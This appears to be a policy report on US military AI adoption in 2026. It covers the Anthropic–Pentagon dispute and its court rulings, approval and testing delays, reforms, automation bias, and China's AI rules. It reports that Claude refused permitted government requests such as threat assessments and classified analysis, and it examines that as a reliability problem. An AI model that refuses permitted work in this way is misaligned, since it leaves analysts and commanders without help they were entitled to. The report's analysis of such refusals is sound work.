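Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, which is a reason to doubt that "lawful" is much of a limit on surveillance. He offered several times to help the department move to another vendor.

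On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. According to an account of the meeting that the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no vendor would have a veto over the department. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without limits. That law lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because a company that endangers the military would not also be essential to it.

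Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that relied on it had six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute supported this ban on commercial activity.

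On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael was still negotiating and emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" (thezvi, *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*). Michael's one remaining demand was to replace "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with" in the clause on bulk collection of data. Anthropic's wording would seem to require a law that permits the collection, while Michael's might only require that no law forbid it. The difference is real but small compared with the claim that Anthropic threatened national security.

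OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. As written, its limits look at least as strict as Anthropic's. OpenAI says its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Critics doubt that these limits are binding. *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, published by thezvi, argues that the contract language OpenAI had shared by then offers almost no protection. Amodei told his staff that the agreed safeguards were "safety theater", though OpenAI was a rival that had just taken over his customer.

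OpenAI says it later obtained better terms, but outsiders can't verify this because the full contract isn't public. A limit that forbids only what the law already forbids is compatible with an "any lawful use" clause, which may be why the Pentagon could accept OpenAI's limits but not Anthropic's.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* explains that Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes at once, in separate letters. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts.

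Section 3252 of Title 10, which covers the military's national security systems, defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) is broader, covering "any person" who may sabotage a product, insert a malicious function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation.

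Lin, who heard the Section 3252 case, blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that Congress wrote Section 3252 to counter covert sabotage, and that a company that openly insists on contract terms is not a saboteur. The department had also skipped required steps. It never explained which milder measures it had considered, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, instead of from the under secretary for intelligence.

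Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public. She did not require the department to buy from Anthropic, and both sides agreed that the department could choose another vendor.

In the FASCSA case, however, the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the designation while it considered the challenge. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed possible financial harm to one company against court interference in how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict". They upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September.

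The decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and so manipulates how the product works. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority's test was what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever its reasons. Katsas wrote that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

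Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. She thought Congress had aimed the law at threats such as foreign sabotage, and warned that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk a designation. Her concern is persuasive because every large AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If a trained refusal counts as manipulation, the definition covers all of these developers, and they are protected mainly by the secretary's choice not to use the power.

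The two rulings can both be right about what counts as a supply-chain risk, because they apply different statutes. Their conclusions about motive are harder to reconcile, since Lin concluded that the government retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. majority concluded that the government excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had extended a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. A week later, 17 former national security officials filed a brief in support. They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and two former national security advisers, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to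 reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*. On 18 November, the government opposed the request, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

### Could Anthropic have halted an operation?

The D.C. Circuit asked whether the department had enough support for its worry about Claude. Whether the worry was correct is a separate question that matters more to the racing argument.

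Michael made the operational case in a four-page memorandum of 2 March, writing that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. On 17 March he told Lin's court that the company's leaders were reasonably likely to alter the model or shut it off before or during an operation. If Anthropic could do this, it would be a serious danger that no commander should accept.

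The government soon stopped pressing the claim. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't access a model once the model is on the department's systems, and the government did not rebut it. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael wrote only about the risk from updates. The government's lawyers eventually said that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

The revised worry was that Anthropic might hand over a new version with hidden changes. Deployed versions of Claude don't change by themselves, so an update means replacing the whole model, and cloud providers and the department test each replacement before approving it. Those tests could miss a hidden change, but that is true for any vendor's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other "black box" models, whose inner workings outsiders can't inspect. That left distrust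 of Anthropic in particular, which Lin attributed to the company's public criticism.

Michael also said that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He based this on a meeting on 4 December 2025, where he said Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. Such a call would be far too slow in some military situations, such as defence against incoming missiles. But by Michael's own account, the department would have had to call only for uses that were otherwise forbidden. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

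Refusals are better evidence for the Pentagon's case. According to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the appeals court's record describes Claude refusing government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. Katsas wrote that, because Anthropic could enforce its contract through training, the department reasonably feared that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

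When Claude refuses an analyst's request for a threat assessment, the analyst loses time, and a commander can't predict when it will happen again. Anthropic built Claude Gov partly to handle more of this work. Press accounts of the ruling don't cover how often Claude refused, how long anyone waited, or whether Claude Gov still refused such requests.

The two limits at the centre of the dispute probably didn't cause these refusals. Reading classified documents and assessing threats is ordinary intelligence work, and the department's usage policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence. A model that refuses tasks its vendor permits needs to be retrained or replaced. An "any lawful use" clause could have stopped Claude's refusals only by obliging Anthropic to fix them.

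The capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026 is the closest case to a blocked mission. Media reports that Anthropic placed in the court record identify it as the sensitive overseas operation in the dispute. The appeals court cited a disagreement over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in that operation.

The episode looks smaller in Lin's order. An unnamed Anthropic executive asked a software supplier a question about the operation, and the record doesn't show whether it concerned law, ethics or Claude's reliability. Michael identified no step Anthropic took to stop the use, and Amodei told the department before the designation that his company had no objection. American forces captured Maduro, so the terms evidently didn't stop the operation.

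The Iran campaign is a larger test of usage policies. Kane and Chaudhry's figure of roughly 1,000 targets in a day implies heavy use at high speed. The Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war even after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports the military's confirmation and its statement that humans make the final decisions.

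Anthropic's terms banned fully autonomous weapons, which left room for a model that ranks targets for people to approve. The reports don't rule out that Claude refused individual requests during the campaign, but they show that a force could use a restricted model to plan strikes.

The Pentagon spent most of 2026 in court trying to show that Anthropic was an operational risk, so it had a strong reason to tell the judges about any mission that Claude had delayed. Neither Lin's account of the record nor the press accounts of the appeals decision mention one. The terms could still have stopped something that the military has kept secret.

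In November, Michael was still describing wider restrictions, telling CNBC that Anthropic doesn't allow its software to be used in battlefield management or weapons development. But RedState, in an article favourable to the Pentagon's victory, lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic permitted. Michael may have been thinking of the stricter commercial terms.

### What the terms delayed and what the ban delayed

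Anthropic's terms delayed one deployment. Talks about GenAI.mil started in the autumn of 2025 and failed around the start of March, so hundreds of thousands of people began using the portal without Claude. They had ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok on unclassified systems, so they lost whatever Claude would have done better than those models. The department shares responsibility for the delay, because it had used Claude for more than a year under a policy with the same two limits and could have put it on the portal under that policy while the argument continued.

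The ban interrupted more use of AI, and it did so within days. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, suspended all Anthropic models on its AI platform. The State Department, the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs cancelled or suspended their use of the models. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and issued stop-work orders to the company.

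Trade associations arguing against the ban told Lin that their members faced terminated contracts and "workflows thrown into disarray", and that some would have to re-engineer the products they sell to the government. The agencies' own messages in the court record show the same effects.

Lin's March injunction in San Francisco reversed part of this. The administration removed the labels covered by her order and allowed employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. But the FASCSA designation stayed in force, so defence contractors still had reason to get rid of Claude.

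The Pentagon's removal schedule suggests that replacing Claude was difficult. Hegseth's formal determination cited an "urgent national security interest", but on 5 March the department's chief information officer gave units 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from their systems. Anthropic's lawyers argued that it was contradictory to ban contractors from using Claude while requiring the company to keep supplying it.

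Claude was the only frontier model on classified networks when Hegseth announced the ban, and the department did not clear the wider group of vendors until May. A unit that switches models also has to repeat the testing, integration and training. By November, Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". Public accounts don't show how long any unit went without a model, or how well the replacements perform.

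The government also made an exception for Anthropic when it wanted a particular capability. In April, according to news reports in Lin's record, the NSA and NASA began deploying Mythos. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk a month earlier. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling. Deploying Mythos at a signals intelligence agency is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic was likely to poison its models.

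Anthropic's refusal of the clause was also a cause of the stoppages, as the Pentagon's supporters can point out, because there would have been no ban if the company had accepted it. But the stoppages were sudden because the Pentagon chose to punish the company publicly and at once. It had slower, less disruptive options. It could have let the contract lapse, or accepted Amodei's offer to help with a handover, and moved units to other models as those became available.

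### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's case rests on accountability for war, since Congress and the president are elected and an AI company's executives are not. Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. He accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but he objects to a company becoming part of critical systems and keeping a say over how the military uses them. A commander who depends on a tool needs to know that it will work, and a vendor's staff usually can't see the intelligence behind an order.

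Anthropic's case is partly technical. It trains and tests Claude, so it knows more than its customers about how the model fails. Amodei presented the limits as advice about the product and deferred to the department on how to run operations.

The argument works better for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. Claude may well be reliable enough to search data about Americans, and Anthropic's objection to surveillance is mostly about what a government should be allowed to do. A company's claim to decide is weakest here, and the law may also be furthest behind the technology.

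An "any lawful use" clause lets the department set many of its own limits, because it can rewrite directive 3000.09, its main rule on autonomous weapons, without Congress. The 17 former officials said the department never explained why it should have mass domestic surveillance at all, or how it could lawfully carry it out.

OpenAI has taken a middle position, at least in public. It says companies should inform these decisions but not make them alone, and it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses. A statute would answer the objection that vendors' limits are undemocratic. It would also bind every supplier equally, so the Pentagon couldn't avoid it by changing vendors.

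President Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, has provisions against vendors disabling AI systems and on ending contracts. A rule against disabling addresses the danger in Michael's original claim. It would change little for a model like Claude Gov, which Anthropic can't reach after delivery, but it would matter for one that runs on the vendor's own servers. Terms for ending a contract matter more in practice, because a unit that loses its model at short notice may have nothing ready to replace it, whether the vendor or the government ends the contract. Neither kind of provision stops a model from refusing requests because of its training. The military has to look for such refusals in its own tests and keep a second model or a trained person available for those the tests miss.

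## How long do the military's own approvals and tests take?

OpenAI won a Pentagon contract in June 2025, and Elon Musk's xAI won one in July. Each was worth up to $200 million, according to *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Military versions of their chatbots, ChatGPT and Grok, went live on GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026, about 14 months later. Developers usually test a new model for days or weeks before release, so the military's part of the process takes much longer than theirs, although the 14 months also include engineering work by the vendors. The department has put other models on classified networks in much less time.

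### From contract to network

The process starts with contracting. The Government Accountability Office (2018) studied 129 weapon system contracts in *DOD Should Develop a Strategy for Assessing Contract Award Time Frames* and found that the time from asking for bids to awarding the contract ranged from less than a month to more than four years. OpenAI and xAI had prototype agreements, which are exempt from much of ordinary procurement law, and their 14 months began only after they had signed.

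The next step is the authorization to operate (ATO). The team that owns the system documents its security controls, such as who can log in, where the data goes and how staff would notice a break-in. Assessors check the controls, and a senior official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. A commander can't tell from an ATO whether the model's answers are right.

The department's own statements suggest that an ATO usually takes months. In a 2026 release on counter-drone weapons, the department promised to cut the time for tested systems "from months to days or weeks", according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Much of that time goes on paperwork. Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley* that the Pentagon is piloting AI agents to do some of it. Stanley, the department's chief AI officer,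 said the agents could replace people who now "type out massive pages of documents every time".

The network also needs accreditation for the kind of data the model will handle. The Pentagon ranks cloud systems by Impact Level. Level 5 is the highest for sensitive but unclassified data, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Levels 6 and 7 are for classified data. To connect to a Level 5 network, a vendor has to build a service that runs separately from its commercial one, according to a defence official in Nextgov's version of the ChatGPT story. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the military's networks, and the NSA then take part in security testing, according to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026).

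In January 2026 Hegseth said that Grok would go live on GenAI.mil "later this month" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). The department announced ChatGPT for the portal on 9 February (MeriTalk, *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*), and in June OpenAI said it would arrive in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). Both products arrived on 31 August. Grok was seven months late, and ChatGPT came 203 days after its announcement and about eight weeks after OpenAI's date.

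The department and OpenAI haven't said how much of this time was spent on testing. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reported "months of security testing" before the launch. Both products went live on the same day, so a shared step may have delayed them, but the department may also have wanted a single launch date.

Some press accounts treated announcements as launches, which made adoption look faster than it was. In February, Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026) said ChatGPT was joining Grok and Gemini on GenAI.mil, when only Gemini was working there. Axios reported the same month that ChatGPT and Grok ran on the military's unclassified systems. That may be true of other systems, but GenAI.mil's users had only Gemini for almost nine months.

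Classified networks got new models sooner. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for Levels 6 and 7 with SpaceX (which supplies Grok), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*). On 10 September Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, and that all the work on Palantir's Maven platform had moved "months ago". He said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

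If Michael is right, ChatGPT reached a classified targeting platform before it reached an unclassified portal for office work. Maven already had an accredited platform and trained users, and the department had reason to hurry because it had ordered units to drop Claude. However, Michael had a reason to describe the switch as painless.

Even under that order, the full replacement missed its 1 September deadline. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a spokesperson confirmed, about eight months after the designation, that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products.

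### Data, tests and weapons reviews

A model on an approved network still needs data. Hegseth's January memo gave offices seven days to justify refusing a data request from the chief AI officer, and 30 days to hand over catalogues of their data.

A deadline for requests doesn't fix the way the military classifies documents. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote in October that outdated procedures were "trapping vital data in stovepipes". He ordered a pilot of AI-assisted classification, with a first version due within 180 days, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. An Air Force notice described hundreds of officials working with old software and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. Faster model releases by developers would not reduce that backlog.

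Test and evaluation has two main parts. Developmental testing checks whether a system does what its specification requires. Operational testing checks whether ordinary troops can use it under realistic conditions. For a language model, testing should include measuring how often it is wrong on the unit's own tasks, trying to trick it, and observing how users respond to its mistakes.

There is no standard duration for testing a language model, and apparently there was no standard method either when NSPM-11, the June memorandum, ordered the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard testing methods within 120 days, by 3 October 2026. Central Command had been using Claude to rank targets in Iran months before the memorandum. The department also has fewer independent testers than it used to. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational testing to 46 people,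 about half its previous size.

New weapons need additional reviews by lawyers, who check that they comply with the law of war, and by safety boards, who check that they won't endanger their own users. Under the counter-drone policy, legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days, counted from when the lawyers have the information they need. Gathering that information could take longer than the review. The services had presumably been repeating safety reviews, because the same policy tells them not to repeat one for the same system, configuration and use unless a change creates a new risk.

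Directive 3000.09 also requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews for an urgent military need. The directive exempts some systems that people supervise, such as those that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles. The department doesn't publish how long these reviews take.

This senior review is the department's strictest for AI, and it doesn't cover a model that ranks targets for people to approve. It therefore can't have delayed the chatbots and planning tools, which are the subject of most of the argument about speed.

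The last step is training. The Pentagon's GenAI Task Force sends small teams to work with units, then relies on trained "champions" to spread what the teams build. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that one team at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, built an AI agent that cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. The figure comes from the task force's own leader, but it suggests that a unit can gain a lot from a model it already has once someone fits the model to its work.

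A Pentagon official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent in September that they can do in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems. The official said GenAI.mil had no interface for connecting other software, and users couldn't build agents or use it in their inbox. Stanley had said on 30 June that the portal hosted more than 100,000 custom agents, so access may vary, or the two may mean different things by "agent". A newer model wouldn't help this official much without those connections.

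### From public release to military use

The table shows when several models and products became available to the public and to the military. The public dates are for the first version of each product, except in the Claude row, which tracks only Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic and Palantir announced in November 2024 that Claude 3 and 3.5 models were available on Palantir's accredited classified platform.

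| Model or product | First public release | First on GenAI.mil (unclassified) | First on classified networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | 31 August 2026 | In use on Maven by September 2026 |
| Grok | November 2023 | 31 August 2026 | In use on Maven by September 2026 |
| Gemini | December 2023 | December 2025 | Agreement announced 1 May 2026; start of use not public |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Never | November 2024, through Palantir |

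The dates in the table are when models became available. Units need more time to make a model part of their routine, so the full adoption lag is longer than the table shows.

The gap of almost four years for ChatGPT is a poor measure of how long approvals take, because the Pentagon signed its contract with OpenAI only in June 2025 and GenAI.mil didn't exist until that December. Some units also had earlier access to OpenAI's models through other suppliers. The 14 months from contract to launch is a better measure, but it doesn't show how old the model behind the product is, because a vendor can put a new model into an old product.

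Claude 3.5 Sonnet took less than five months to reach Palantir's platform. Palantir had already completed the slow process of getting the platform accredited for secret data, so Anthropic could add a model to it. A military that wants new models quickly therefore benefits most from an already approved platform that allows models to be replaced.

Without such a platform, the military falls further behind with each release. ChatGPT launched on GenAI.mil 203 days after it was announced. If every new model took that long, a developer that released models 73 days apart, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, would release two newer ones before the military could use the first.

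### The 2026 reforms

The January memo's 30-day target for putting new models into use addresses this problem. The memo told the chief AI officer to arrange a delivery schedule with vendors. It also made meeting the target a "primary procurement criterion", so a vendor that can't deliver a military version quickly may lose business. The Pentagon has since renamed the chief AI officer's office the Superintelligence Office, according to UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office*.

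Kane and Chaudhry attribute a one-month deadline to NSPM-11 too, but its public text contains only a request that agencies make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". The memorandum's 120-day procurement review, due by 3 October, may speed up later purchases, but it doesn't require any model to be in use by a particular date.

No model is publicly known to have met the 30-day target. ChatGPT and Grok could have come close only if the versions installed on 31 August were very new. Michael mentioned "newer versions" of ChatGPT on Maven but didn't specify which versions or give a date. The closest case is the NSA's deployment of Mythos, which began the same month that Anthropic first gave the model to selected partners. The target didn't apply because the model hadn't been publicly released, and nobody has said how many people used it. But the deployment suggests that a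 defence agency can start using a model within weeks when its leaders badly want the capability.

The memo assigns the job of cutting delays to the Barrier Removal Board, which meets under Michael and can send obstacles up to the deputy secretary. The board can waive requirements that aren't in statute, including many of the department's own rules on ATOs, testing and weapons reviews, such as Directive 3000.09. It can't waive acts of Congress, such as the federal law on information security or the law requiring operational tests of major weapons before full production.

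Congress included nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Many speed up adoption, but others order the defence department to write standards and policies for its use of AI.

*Governance as a "Blocker"* objects that the memo turns oversight from a baseline into a "negotiable exception" and assumes that speed and governance can only gain at each other's expense. Kane and Chaudhry, by contrast, welcomed the removal of old barriers. The two views are compatible, because a board with broad powers can remove useless rules now and useful ones later. The board would be easier to judge if it published its waivers and how much time each one saved.

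The counter-drone policy is a better model in this respect. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes it as an attempt to reform historically lengthy approvals. The policy gives every approval an owner and a timeline, and a requester notifies the secretary's office if an official hasn't acted within 30 days. Officials must put any refusal in writing and should reuse earlier test data for comparable systems. The policy would save time mostly by reducing waiting and repeated testing, though systems would still have to pass their tests.

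Other parts of the department have kept their checks. Rules that took effect on 8 September require reviewers to treat AI-written code as unverified and to test it about as rigorously as human-written code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must approve AI-generated changes to functions that affect safety or security. Teams may use only AI services with formal cybersecurity approval.

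### Results so far

The number of vendors cleared for the most highly classified networks rose from one to eight. They are the seven in the announcement of 1 May and, by ExecutiveGov's count, Oracle. Several mainly sell chips or cloud computing, so the military didn't gain eight frontier models, but it did reduce its dependence on one company. Michael said relying on a single model would be a mistake even without the dispute with Anthropic, because the lead among developers changes so often.

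More vendors also mean more testing. If only four of the eight supplied frontier models, and each replaced its model every three months, testers would have to evaluate 16 new models a year. Kane and Chaudhry say the department has not added evaluation facilities, staff or legal capacity to match. If they are right, the department will have to choose between testing some models lightly and making units wait for them.

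GenAI.mil grew from 80,000 users at launch to 1.5 million in June, according to Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. Constantin calls these daily users, but the department's own figures count everyone who has ever used the portal, so "daily" is probably a mistake. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported almost 1.7 million users by the start of July. When ChatGPT and Grok launched on the portal two months later, the department still gave a figure of just over 1.7 million, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. By then, more than half of the department's three million people had tried the portal, but growth had slowed sharply.

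The department says some users save a great deal of time. It told Congress in May that nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used the portal to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks. According to Military Times, the work traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. There was no control group, and the account doesn't compare the order's quality with that of orders produced the traditional way. But even a much smaller saving would be greater than what the military could gain by getting a model a few weeks earlier.

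The reformers' own showcase projects have done worse. The January memo named seven "pace-setting projects", covering drone swarms, battle management, simulation and other uses, and required first demonstrations with real users by 9 July. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. The projects were late even though they had the secretary's personal backing and a board to remove obstacles, which suggests that approvals weren't the only thing holding them back. Nobody has publicly explained the delay.

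The update of Directive 3000.09 was due by 3 September, 90 days after NSPM-11, but no new version is publicly known. Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026) warned in June that the update could radically change how the United States approaches AI-enabled warfare. People also disagree about what the directive should cover. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, noted that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, though he wants the definitions updated, not replaced.

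### What hurried testing can cost

Kane and Chaudhry argue that rushing tests slows adoption. If nobody has identified how a model fails, operators discover the failures themselves, stop trusting the model and work around it. The military then has a new model on its networks that few people use for anything important. The department would meet Hegseth's deadline for deployment, but actual adoption would take longer than if it had spent another month on tests.

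They support this with figures on how unreliable language models can be. On the HalluLens benchmark, frontier models made up answers to between roughly 27% and 85% of short factual questions. When asked about things that don't exist, they invented an answer up to 94% of the time. The benchmark dates from early 2025, so current models may do better, and its questions are designed to provoke errors. The wide range matters more than either end of it, because it means a unit can't tell from a model's general reputation how often it will be wrong on the unit's own work.

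The evidence that people abandon untested systems is weaker. GenAI.mil has attracted 1.7 million users even though language models are known to make things up. One official told Vincent that staff must run work through AI at least once before bringing it into the office. Hegseth's plan to tie funding to usage also gives managers a reason to push a tool whether or not people trust it. Trusting a model too much may therefore be a greater danger than abandoning it.

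Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when there is reason to doubt it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment on this bias with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The researchers varied how competent the adviser was said to be and measured how much each participant knew about AI.

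People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. People's reliance also depended on how the adviser was described, so telling operators that experts have tested a system thoroughly can change how much they defer to it.

This finding is awkward for a rapid rollout because GenAI.mil has given hundreds of thousands of people their first regular experience of AI at work, moving many of them from knowing nothing to knowing a little. The study's participants were members of the public who faced no consequences for a wrong answer, so trained soldiers may behave differently. But NSPM-11 gave the departments until October, ten months after the portal opened, to develop a training curriculum.

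High speed makes mistakes harder to catch. On the first day of the Iran war, there were a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Kane and Chaudhry cite a later figure of 5,000 in a day, or one every 17 seconds. Each reviewer may have had much longer, since many people can review targets at the same time. Still, a reviewer who has to keep up with that pace has little time to investigate a recommendation that looks precise and plausible.

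In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its two crew. The battery's software had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a January 2005 report. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The equipment for recognising friendly aircraft had performed badly, as it had in many earlier training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had ever properly fixed it.

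Patriot had been in service for almost two decades by then, so a rushed approval didn't cause these deaths. The exercises had revealed the fault, but the military kept using the system without correcting it. A long test period therefore doesn't guarantee safety. The case is still a reason not to treat tests as an obstacle, because a department in a hurry is even less likely to stop and fix the faults that tests reveal.

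### Field use as a test

The reformers reply, with good reason, that laboratory tests miss much of what matters. Real users ask questions no tester thought of, and real networks fail in unexpected ways. Hegseth's memo makes "continuous field experimentation" the department's measure of success. The Fort Campbell team worked this way, watching the cyber officers do the job and fixing the agent on the spot, which is hard to do from a test centre.

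How well this works depends on how rare and how costly the failures are. Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance of seeing no failure in n uses is (1 − p) to the power n. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, a tester has to see no failures in about

**n = 3 / p uses.**

Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 uses without a failure. If one in a hundred of GenAI.mil's users asked it one question each day, the portal would reach that number in about four hours. Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in the entire 2003 war. The military can therefore learn a great deal about a drafting tool from an afternoon of field use, but very little from field use about how often a missile battery makes a fatal error. Live tests before fielding also provide too few uses, so testers of such weapons rely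 heavily on simulation.

The calculation also assumes that someone notices each failure. A soldier will usually notice when a chatbot fills in a travel form wrongly, but an invented detail in an intelligence report can go unnoticed until someone acts on it, as with the false report about the Chinese ship. Michael's evidence that Maven's users prefer ChatGPT has the same weakness, because users can tell at once which model is faster but not which is right more often.

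Who judges the test results also matters. Hegseth's September plan for autonomous forces, Project Agincourt, calls for a purchasing process built on rapid testing and fielding. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* names a single task force as responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. Combining these roles should speed up learning, since the people who find a problem can change the tactics or training themselves. But the same commander would then be responsible for both getting the system into use and deciding whether it is good enough.

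The department's counter-drone policy already lets officials grant interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests show that the risk is low or manageable. A commander could treat a new model the same way, letting it summarise reports in its first month but rank targets only after the unit has checked its error rate on old cases. The 30-day target could then apply to summarising reports without forcing the unit to use the model to rank targets that soon.

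## Do China's developers and armed forces face fewer constraints?

Chinese companies, unlike American ones, need government clearance before they offer a chatbot to the public. This counts against the claim that rivals face fewer constraints, the fourth step in the argument for cutting American checks. The claim is stronger for China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which don't need that clearance and can run Chinese models that no vendor can withdraw. But the PLA has its own tests and secrecy rules, and Chinese military authors complain about many of the same obstacles as American officials do.

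### China's rules for public AI services

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, as any general chatbot could, the company must carry out a security assessment and file the details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The measures also require services to uphold "core socialist values".

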